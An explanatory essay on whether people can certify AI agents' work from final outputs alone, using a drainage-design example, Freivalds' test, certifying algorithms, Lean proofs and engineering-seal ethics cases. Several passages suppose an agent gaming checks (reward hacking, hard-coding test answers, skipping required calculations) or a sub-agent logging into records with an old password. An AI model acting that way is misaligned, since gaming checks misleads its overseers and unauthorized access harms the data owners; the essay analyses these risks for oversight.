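# Certifying the work of AI systems from final outputs alone

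## What a certificate claims when the steps are hidden

To certify a piece of work is to vouch for it to people who did not do it and mostly cannot judge it. An engineer seals drawings, or an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, and a client, bank or building authority then relies on the signature. When a few people in one office do the work, the signer can ask them how they did it. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as search, code or email, now take on long tasks of this kind and often return only the finished product. The signer then has to decide whether that product alone shows that the work behind it was correct.

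Suppose a client orders a drainage design for a new housing estate. The engineering firm gives the job to an AI agent, which splits it among four sub-agents. One gathers rainfall, soil and survey data, another calculates flows and pipe sizes, a third draws the plans, and the last checks the result. A licensed engineer at the firm receives only the drawings and must seal them before the client can build.

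The drawings are the deliverable, the finished product that the firm hands over, and the engineer is the certifier. The delegation chain runs from the client through the firm and the agent to the sub-agents, with each party, human or AI, passing part of its task to the next. A hidden step is any action, decision or result along the chain that the engineer cannot see. An engineer who judges the job only by examining or testing the drawings is relying on output inspection.

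Audit firms are already preparing for a similar arrangement. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), in *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), tells the UK auditors it regulates that an orchestrating language model may interpret the goal, draw up a work programme, and combine what the other components return. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, write that whoever delegates a task also passes on authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. In the drainage case, that is formally the engineer whose name is on the seal.

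### Three claims under one seal

A seal can stand for at least three claims. The product claim is that the deliverable meets its specification. For example, if the builder follows the drawings, the pipes will carry the runoff from the storm named in the client's brief. The process claim is that the parties properly carried out the required steps, such as calculating the flow for every branch of the network and separately checking each calculation. The conduct claim is that no person or system in the chain did anything forbidden while producing the work.

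Each claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the city's official rainfall table contains a misprint. The sub-agents use the table, as the design code requires, and do every calculation and check properly, but the pipes are still too small. Or suppose the calculation sub-agent skips the calculations for the side branches and gives them all a standard diameter. The diameter happens to be large enough, so the estate drains, but a required step never took place. Or suppose the data sub-agent finds the county's soil records behind a login and gets in with a password from an old email. The soil data are genuine and the drawings are correct, but the engineer has sealed work that relied on unauthorized access.

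A client who ordered only dry streets has some reason to ignore how the work was done if they can test everything that matters about the product. They have less reason if the same agent will size the pipes on the next estate, because a shortcut that worked once by luck will not keep working, and the county has no reason to ignore it at all. Regulators also look beyond the output, at least in auditing. The FRC lists both the risk of a deficient output and the risk of a methodology that fails auditing standards even where the output is appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some actions, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, cannot be undone, so a fault in conduct can do its damage before the certifier has anything to inspect.

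### What the drawings can prove

The product claim is about the drawings and the site, so the engineer can in principle settle it with the drawings, reliable site data and a calculator, without learning anything about the sub-agents. The process and conduct claims are about the past, and logic limits what any inspector, however skilled, can learn about them from the deliverable.

Different histories can end in the same deliverable. Let *d* be the drawings and *H(d)* the set of all histories that could have produced them. The drawings prove a fact about their own history only if that fact is true of every history in *H(d)*. A 450 mm pipe on the plan is compatible with a full flow calculation, a size copied from the neighbouring estate, or a guess. The plan therefore cannot prove that a calculation took place, and studying it more closely will not help, because it contains no further evidence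 of how the size was chosen. The stolen password may also have left no trace on the plan.

Some facts about the past do survive the test. If the plans show, in exactly the right place, an old culvert that appears on no public map, then someone surveyed the ground or got the position from someone who did. Even this conclusion assumes that the position wasn't a lucky guess. What belongs in *H(d)* depends on what the engineer has grounds to rule out, and those grounds usually come from outside the plans. For example, an engineer who knows that the firm's software cannot issue a plan until its calculation module has run can rule out a copied pipe size.

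### How much a pass is worth

The drawings can be evidence that the work is sound even if they don't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often sound work passes inspection than unsound work does.

A chain is sound if every party in it did its work as required. In this example, 90% of chains are sound. The engineer's inspection passes 98% of sound work and wrongly flags the other 2%, which is its false-positive rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 jobs under two inspections that differ only in how often they pass unsound work.

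| | Unsound work passes 60% of the time | Unsound work passes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound jobs that pass, of 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Unsound jobs that pass, of 100 | 60 | 5 |
| All jobs that pass | 942 | 887 |
| Share of passes that are sound | about 94% | over 99% |

The weaker inspection raises the engineer's confidence that the chain is sound from 90% to about 94%, so roughly one sealed design in sixteen still comes from an unsound chain. The stronger inspection reduces that to about one in 177.

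The table follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that work is sound after it passes inspection equal the odds before inspection, here 9 to 1, multiplied by the pass rate of sound work divided by the pass rate of unsound work. If 98% of sound work and 60% of unsound work pass, that ratio is about 1.63 and the odds rise to 14.7 to 1. If only 5% of unsound work passes, the ratio is 19.6 and the odds rise to about 176 to 1. Nearly all the room for improvement is in lowering the pass rate of unsound work. An inspection that passed every sound design but still passed 60% of unsound ones would raise the ratio only from 1.63 to 1.67.

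The rate at which unsound work passes depends partly on the engineer's skill and partly on how often unsound work produces the same drawings as sound work. If six unsound chains in ten end in drawings that a sound chain could equally have produced, even a perfect reader of drawings will pass those six. More training or time can't bring the rate below 60% unless the engineer also fails sound work. If a break-in leaves no trace in the drawings, sound and unsound work pass equally often. The ratio of the two pass rates is then 1, so a pass doesn't change the engineer's confidence in the work.

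The engineer also cannot determine these rates from the drawings. They have to come from earlier jobs in which somebody checked how the work was done, and they can change over time. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits loopholes in the measure that its designers reward. If developers train a drainage agent on whether its drawings pass inspection, the agent may partly learn how to pass inspection rather than how to produce sound drawings. Unsound work would then pass more often even though the inspection had not changed.

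### Long chains and long tasks

The starting figure of 90% may be too high for a long job. If a job takes 50 steps, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, then all 50 succeed with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. If an engineer starts at 61% confidence, a pass on the weaker inspection raises it to about 71%, and a pass on the stronger one raises it to about 97%.

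The multiplication assumes that sub-agents fail independently, which is a simplification. Sub-agents that run on the same underlying model tend to fail together, so more chains finish without a failure than the multiplication implies, but the checking sub-agent is also more likely to miss the calculating sub-agent's errors. Some errors are harmless or corrected by a later step, while others grow. The FRC warns that small errors can become significant as further components process them, and that information can lose its meaning along the way even when each component performs as it should. For example, one summary might shorten a requirement for a hundred-year storm to "the design storm", and the next might turn that into a ten-year storm.

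*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Agents can now manage much longer sequences. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main result: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models have progressed less on work that calls for judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and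 METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Estimates based on everyday work give much shorter task lengths. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents working unaided completed 46% of its internal research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At those rates, the tasks that agents complete half the time are a few hours long at most, far short of a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* requires 80% success and estimates task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

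The rates come from research and software tasks that staff choose to delegate, so they do not carry over to drainage. They do make it likely that an agent given a job of several days will sometimes return work that looks finished but isn't. According to TechRadar, OpenAI found that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

### Why the engineer sees only the drawings

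The engineer could ask to see more. Several obstacles stand in the way, and only some of them involve a wish to conceal.

Trade secrecy is one reason the steps may be hidden. The vendor of the drainage agent may treat its instructions and division of labour as confidential. Even an invited reviewer can run into this, as METR did at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement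 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive material that could also have shown rivals how to go faster. Readers of METR's assessment are in roughly the same position as the engineer with the drawings. They are somewhat better off because METR described the gaps that mattered to its conclusions, while a drainage plan doesn't mark where a calculation is missing.

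Much of a model's own reasoning is also hidden. Current language models usually generate a long stretch of working text before they answer, and several developers show customers only a summary of it. Some of the working is lost even inside the system. The FRC notes that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that an orchestrator may compress earlier material to make room. Nobody can recover what the compression removed unless another component keeps a copy.

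Even full access to the steps would not solve the problem of volume. In October 2026, each researcher at OpenAI ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Someone who spent a whole working day reading at the pace the agents worked would get through less than a fifth of that day's work. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne, who describes the result as "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable".

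Subcontracting hides steps in a more ordinary way. The calculation sub-agent might buy a rainfall analysis from another company's agent and receive only a number. The engineer's firm has no contract with that company and may not know that it took part. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to delegate routinely to other agents, including some they have never worked with before. They apply the principal–agent problem from economics, in which whoever does the work has its own aims and may withhold information. They also worry about long chains in which each agent passes instructions along without questioning them. In such a chain, even the party one level up may see only a result.

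### Five answers

Before AI agents existed, several professions already had to vouch for work they could not fully see, and they used different remedies. One view, common in computer science, is that how an answer was produced does not matter if it comes with a witness, extra data that lets anyone confirm the answer with little computation. US engineering law requires responsible charge, meaning that whoever seals the work must directly control and personally supervise it. Auditors look for an audit trail, a record of steps, inputs, intermediate results and approvals that the parties make as they work. Manufacturers cannot verify the output of special processes such as welding by later measurement, so they rely on process validation, documented trials held in advance to show that the process reliably gives good results. Another approach uses attestations, signed statements that a stated piece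 of work was done or checked. Each party in the chain vouches for the one directly below it, and the engineer relies on the signatures.

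## The view that a checkable output is enough

Some answers are hard to find and easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a series of trial divisions, but anyone who receives 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication, whether a careful mathematician found them or a program guessed. Where a check is reliable and takes much less effort than the work, a certifier can establish the product claim without knowing anything about the producer's honesty or method. The engineer in the drainage case would not have to read days of agent activity or ask a vendor for its trade secrets. How much this helps the engineer depends on how much of the work has such a check.

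### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and much of scientific computing consists of multiplying matrices. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a delegation problem in which Alice lacks the computing power to multiply *A* by *B*, so she sends both to Bob and gets back a matrix *C* that may contain errors. She wants to know whether *C* equals *AB* without doing the multiplication herself.

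Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this in the 1970s. Alice tosses a coin *n* times to fill a column *r* with zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *r*. If Bob's answer is right, the two columns always agree, so any difference proves that *C* is wrong. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while computing the full product takes a trillion.

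Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but Bob returns 51 instead of 50. Alice's coin tosses can produce four columns.

| Random column *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
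| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

Half the columns expose Bob's error, and at least half would expose any other wrong answer, whatever its size. The University of Washington's *Randomized algorithms* gives a short proof. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* times *r*ⱼ plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Suppose Alice tosses the coin for *r*ⱼ last. The two possible values of entry *i* differ by *d*, so at most one of them can be zero, and she misses the error with probability at most 1/2. The probability that twenty independent rounds all miss it is at most (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million.

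With exact arithmetic, the test also never rejects a correct product. If Alice starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the product is right, passing 20 rounds raises the odds to more than 9 million to 1, without her needing any opinion of Bob.

Bob must not know her coin tosses in advance. If he knows that *r* will be (1, 0), he only has to get the first column right and can fill the second with anything. A fixed check also misses some accidental errors. For example, an older scheme by Huang and Abraham compares row and column totals, so it misses an error that adds 1 in two opposite corners of a 2 × 2 block and subtracts 1 in the other two, because every total stays the same. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many error patterns escape that scheme. Researchers have tried for decades to match Freivalds'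 speed on all matrices without random numbers, and Bennett and colleagues describe this as still out of reach.

How much work checking saves also depends on the problem. *Maverick* (2026) applies Freivalds' test to language-model computations that a user delegates to someone else's machine. It notes that the test saves nothing for multiplying a matrix by a single column, because checking the answer then takes about as much work as computing it.

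### Answers that come with a witness

Alice could check *C* using only the two original matrices. Many answers, especially "no", contain much less that the recipient can check, so computer scientists have designed algorithms that return a witness along with the answer. In *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn and Schweitzer describe how a user supplies an input *x*, receives an output *y* and a witness *w*, and checks that *w* proves *y* is correct for *x*. The user can then be sure of the output without trusting the program.

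A contractor wants to divide its crews between a day shift and a night shift, but some pairs of crews share a machine and so cannot work the same shift. The crews are the points of a graph, and an edge joins each conflicting pair. A valid schedule exists exactly when the graph is bipartite, meaning that one can colour every point red or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour.

If the program answers "yes", the witness is the rota itself, and the contractor checks that it puts each conflicting pair on different shifts. If the answer is "no", the witness is a loop of conflicts linking an odd number of crews. Suppose crew A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A works days, then B must work nights, C days, D nights and E days, but E cannot share a shift with A. The contractor only needs to check that these five conflicts are on the original list.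 If they are, the "no" is correct regardless of how many other crews there are, how the program searched them, or whether it had bugs.

The contractor still has to trust the checking step and understand why an odd loop rules out two shifts, but both are far simpler than the search program. Someone who runs a checker without following the argument is trusting whoever wrote the checker instead of whoever wrote the solver. That may still be an improvement, because a checker has less in it to get wrong.

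Witnesses can sometimes prove that nothing better exists. A program can show that a pipe network carries at most 500 litres a second from one point to another by naming a set of pipes that every route must cross and whose capacities add up to 500. Other claims of this type have no known short witness. For example, anyone can check the length of a route through a thousand sites by adding up the distances, but nobody knows how to prove briefly, in every case, that no shorter route exists. An agent that reports "the cheapest design that meets the brief" may therefore be able to prove that its design meets the brief, but not that it is the cheapest.

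A witness also proves the output correct only for the input supplied. The drainage engineer could ask the agent for the flow in every pipe and check that flows balance at each junction and stay within capacity. This check would not catch a misprint in the rainfall table, because the witness and the design both rely on it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can serve as a witness for a much wider range of claims, provided that someone can check it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Lean's kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It checks a proof in the same way even if an AI model found it by methods nobody understands. The user must also confirm that the proof adds no axioms and does not contain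 "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing step.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In ordinary mathematics, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In Lean, dividing whole numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2, 1/3 and all later terms equal zero unless the author specifies another kind of number. Without that specification, Lean will accept a valid proof that the sum never exceeds 1. Every step of the proof is correct, but the theorem is not the one a mathematician would expect from the formula. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement, including every definition it uses, with the intended theorem.

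People usually have much less to read if they review only the problem and leave the proof to a program. On the Lean project's leaderboard for AI systems, for example, people review each proposed problem before it joins the benchmark, and a program checks the submitted solutions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without one could be faulty.

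OpenAI withdrew the first preprints a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The kernel catches errors like a wrong sign if the formal proof follows the written one.

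Outside confirmation has been slower. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The most specific outside judgment in Infobae's overview by late November was a forecast from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version, which somebody has to check by following the whole argument. When a Lean version exists, a mathematician who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions.

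Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures matter when estimating how far to trust the unformalized manuscripts, which depends on the model's record and on how OpenAI chose what to publish. Someone checking a single Lean proof doesn't need them, because other failed attempts don't affect whether that proof is valid.

A Lean proof can also cover less than its readers suppose. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and released a paper with accompanying Lean code. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared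 the paper with the code and found that they do not match. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the code needs five more, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues reproduce the effect with the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression gives 1. They asked the model to translate that argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A model that revises its translation until Lean accepts it can stop at any valid proof of the theorem, including one that silently corrects the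 original. Lean then certifies the theorem even though the written proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch therefore gives little reason to doubt the theorem. It matters to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper, since the kernel may never have checked that lemma as written there. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Their argument concerns all possible texts, and people can still compare one paper with its code, as the three of them did.

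People can check a proof only if they have it. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is published, outsiders have to rely on the company and the committee.

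### Tests and samples

Most deliverables come with neither a short witness nor a formal proof, so certifiers test them or check a sample. Suppose the client orders a program that sizes drainage pipes, and the engineer tests it on 300 storms for which the right answers are known. Even if the program makes no mistakes, the engineer still has to estimate how often it might fail in use.

If the program fails on a proportion *p* of storms, it passes all *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time.

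This is much weaker than Freivalds' test. Twenty clean rounds of that test leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a wrong matrix, whereas 20 clean trials of the pipe program only put its failure rate below about 15%. Freivalds' test is stronger because any error in a matrix product, however small, affects at least half of Alice's possible columns. A bug in the pipe program may affect one storm in ten thousand, and there is no mathematical guarantee that it will appear more often. The engineer would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure in a million. The same difficulty limits sterility sampling in drug manufacture.

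The rule has several conditions that are easy to break in ordinary practice. The trials have to be independent. If the engineer makes 300 test storms by rescaling one historical storm, they may all miss the same bug and count as only a few independent trials. Counting manuscripts as separate trials would also be misleading, because the sign error in OpenAI's collection caused three withdrawals at once. The trials have to resemble actual use, so testing only in gentle rain is not enough. The engineer also has to be able to recognize a failure, which is difficult if the "right" answers come from another copy of the same model.

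If the program fails three of the 300 trials, the agent fixes it, and it then passes all 300, the engineer still cannot claim a failure rate below 1%, because the agent may have repaired only those three cases. The rule applies again once the repaired program is tested on 300 new storms.

The bound does not hold when the producer can foresee the tests. An agent that knows the 300 storms can write a program that stores 300 answers and returns a standard pipe for everything else. The program passes every trial but may fail on almost every other storm. Reward hacking can have the same result without dishonest intent. In practice, too, faulty software can produce acceptable test results.

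Engineers can apply Freivalds's remedy by finalizing the program first, then testing it on conditions drawn at random from those it will meet, without revealing the tests to the producer beforehand. The rule of three then holds even if the producer is dishonest, but it applies only to the program's average performance over those conditions. A program that fails only in one rare type of storm can still pass, and a producer who knows which type is rare can hide a fault there.

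### Incomplete specifications

All these checks compare the deliverable with a written requirement, which may leave out something the client cares about. Suppose the brief for the estate specifies only the design storm and the maximum cost. A design could pass a perfect check against the brief and still have manholes that no maintenance crew can reach, or send the water into a neighbour's garden.

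A defender of output inspection can answer that the brief was incomplete. An engineer who watched every step would have worked from the same brief, so the solution is to add the missing requirement. This is a good answer in fields with mature design codes, where generations of failures have exposed many of the gaps, but it is weaker for new kinds of work. A human engineer usually meets some unwritten requirements out of professional habit, while reward hacking can lead an AI agent to exploit whatever the check omits. A gap that was harmless when a human engineer did the work can therefore matter when an AI agent does it.

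Mathematicians similarly want papers they can understand and build on, but Lean does not check whether OpenAI's manuscripts meet either requirement. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found the citations better in those he looked at. Techno-Science adds that a formal proof does not establish that a result is new or important. A client can write "readable" or "original" into a specification, but somebody then has to judge whether the deliverable qualifies, and neither quality has a quick and conclusive test.

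### Properties that no finite test can show

Some requirements, such as "the program never returns a pipe that is too small," must hold for every storm that anyone might enter, and a finite number of tests can't cover them all. A program could pass every test and still contain an instruction to halve all pipe sizes after a certain date.

One formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so a client who needs certainty can require the agent to deliver a proof with the program, or choose a simpler program for which a proof is feasible. The client can also restrict the inputs to a list short enough to test completely. These methods can let the engineer check a claim that software will never do something. They help less with soil, concrete and weather. A proof that a pipe will carry a given flow for 60 years applies to a model of the pipe, and the engineer needs measurements to know how closely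 the real pipe will match that model.

### Process and conduct

As with the drainage drawings, a correct answer can hide misconduct, because Freivalds' test gives the same result whether Bob computed the matrix on his own machine or on a stolen account.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an early version of Astra, and Willison (2026) notes that a public repository held Lean versions. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results use ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. Lean's kernel does not check citations, so a proof passes whether or not it credits the people whose ideas it uses. A more serious dispute, which the Lean code cannot settle, followed the Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Infobae, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data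 and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

One reply is to demand more evidence. Cryptographic proofs, for instance, can show that a particular program ran on particular inputs. They can support a claim about how the work was done, but the certifier then relies on evidence beyond the final output. The other reply is to certify less. The drainage engineer could state on the seal that it certifies only that the drawings meet the brief, not how the agent produced them or obtained its data. A client who only wants streets that don't flood might accept that, but a building authority whose rules require an independent check of every calculation could not.

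## The view that the certifier must have directed the work

In the United States, the drainage engineer usually could not seal the drawings on those terms, even with a note limiting what the seal covers. Each state sets its own rules for engineers' seals, but many draw on a model law from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings the state licensing boards together. The model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), this means that the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions personally or has authority over the people who make them. Someone who only reviews the drawings afterwards does not meet the definition.

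An engineer who seals drawings also vouches that a competent person was in control while the design took shape. State boards keep strict sealing rules to protect public health, safety and welfare, as NSPE notes. A drawing shows what the designers decided but often not why, or which alternatives they rejected, so someone who took part knows things that a later reviewer has to guess. The rules also stop engineers from selling their signatures to anyone with a set of plans, a practice known as plan-stamping. In 1986, North Carolina's board reprimanded an engineer and fined him $300 for sealing waterline plans that he had neither prepared nor directed, according to a later case file from the Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing.

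An older Wisconsin rule, kept in the Wisconsin Legislature's archive, did not let an engineer accept full liability as a substitute for controlling the work. Its definition of responsible charge excluded assuming responsibility for work without controlling it, casually reviewing finished plans, and delegating any decision that required professional judgment.

NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a proposal to define the seal in the model law as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". NCEES presents the change as a clarification and gives no sign that it wants to relax responsible charge, although an engineer might argue that someone can control a document, by correcting or withholding it, without having controlled the work behind it. States would have to adopt the wording before it bound anyone.

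### An AI-drafted report and an AI-drafted design

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) concerns an environmental engineer who used AI for two jobs at the same site. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on the society's code of ethics, reached a different conclusion about each job.

The first job was a report on an organic compound that had become a contaminant of concern, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had observed for more than a year. The engineer gave the client's information to an AI text generator and refined the draft with a few prompts. They checked key facts against journal articles and ran the phrasing through a search engine to rule out copying. The second job was a set of plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. The engineer put the client's information into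 an AI drafting tool they had never used, gave the output a cursory review, and adjusted some elements to suit the site. A mentor who used to review the engineer's reports had recently retired.

The client was broadly satisfied with the report, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The code forbids engineers to sign documents that they did not prepare under their "direction and control". The Board held that the report met this condition because the engineer had reviewed it thoroughly, cross-checked the facts and made adjustments. It still ruled the use of AI partly unethical, because the engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and had left out technical citations. The Board did not object to AI drafting tools in themselves, but it ruled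 that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans before sealing them. It compared responsible use of AI to directing an intern, and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it.

The opinion is inconsistent about whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI's contribution. In its discussion, the Board treats that contribution as large enough to warrant disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit, but it concludes that the engineer had no duty to disclose it unless the contract required it.

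The ruling on the report is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which the Board quotes in the same opinion. For both documents, the engineer supplied the information and then worked on a draft from the software in much the same way. The main difference was how well they checked the draft. If later checking cannot amount to control, the report should have failed too. One possible defence is that much of the report described known facts, which journal articles could confirm, while the plans contained design decisions that the engineer should have made. The Board insists that technology must not replace engineering judgment, but it does not say how it would have ruled if the engineer had recalculated every dimension in the plans and compared every feature with the regulations.

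The Board inferred the poor supervision partly from the errors in the plans. If the drafting tool had happened to get the dimensions and safety features right, the client would have had little reason to complain, even though the engineer's supervision would have been just as poor. The person in charge committed the breach of confidentiality, and nobody could have found it by reading the report.

### How much checking counts as control

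The emphasis on checking goes back to a dispute about large engineering firms. In NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, Case 86-2, a chief engineer sealed plans by his staff, some of them unlicensed graduates. He helped set the concept and requirements of each design, reviewed elements of it along the way and answered technical questions. The firm had too many projects for him to check every design in detail, so he relied on his confidence in the people he had hired. The Board ruled it unethical for him to seal plans that he had not prepared, or "which he has not checked and reviewed in detail".

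Read literally, the "or" forbids an engineer from sealing anything somebody else prepared, even after a perfect check. The Board reasoned similarly when it took the dictionary meanings of "direction" and "control" to suggest that the engineer would have to perform every task personally.

Many engineers objected that ordinary firms did not work like this. In NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, Case 90-6, which concerned computer-aided drafting, the Board revised its earlier conclusion. It would now allow the chief engineer to seal plans he had not personally prepared, as long as he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail". It explained that the code should not set an impossible standard. The Board called this a clarification, not a reversal, but the new wording drops the requirement of personal preparation and seems to allow a less thorough check. It also does not clearly help the chief engineer,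 who had sealed plans without having time to check them all. The Board also warned against adopting a computer's solution without understanding it just because the system had worked well before.

In a later case, NSPE describes a public agency that chose the repair method for each stretch of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to design such repairs and reviewed the drawings before delivery. The agency had not shared its data on the condition of the lines, so the engineer could not verify its choice of methods. The Board ruled that the engineer could not ethically seal the drawings, because the firm had made none of the engineering decisions.

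The Board was more lenient towards an engineer who certified that site evaluations followed engineering principles, although only technicians had visited the sites. NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* describes how the technicians brought back photographs and other information for the engineer to review. NSPE requires the engineer to exercise direction and control and to review the staff's material carefully and in detail. The engineer was certifying how the site visits were conducted without having attended them, but had much more to go on than a finished report.

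| Work | Engineer's part in producing it | Engineer's check | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans by a chief engineer's staff | Helped set concept and requirements | Not in detail | Unethical to seal |
| Computer-drafted plans | Directed the people drafting | In some detail | Ethical to seal |
| Utility repair drawings | Made no design decisions | Against the agency's instructions | Unethical to seal |
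| Technicians' site evaluations | Directed the staff but did not visit | Careful and detailed | Ethical to certify |
| AI-drafted report | Supplied information, refined prompts | Thorough | Enough control, but other breaches |
| AI-drafted plans | Supplied information, adjusted elements | Cursory | Unethical to seal |

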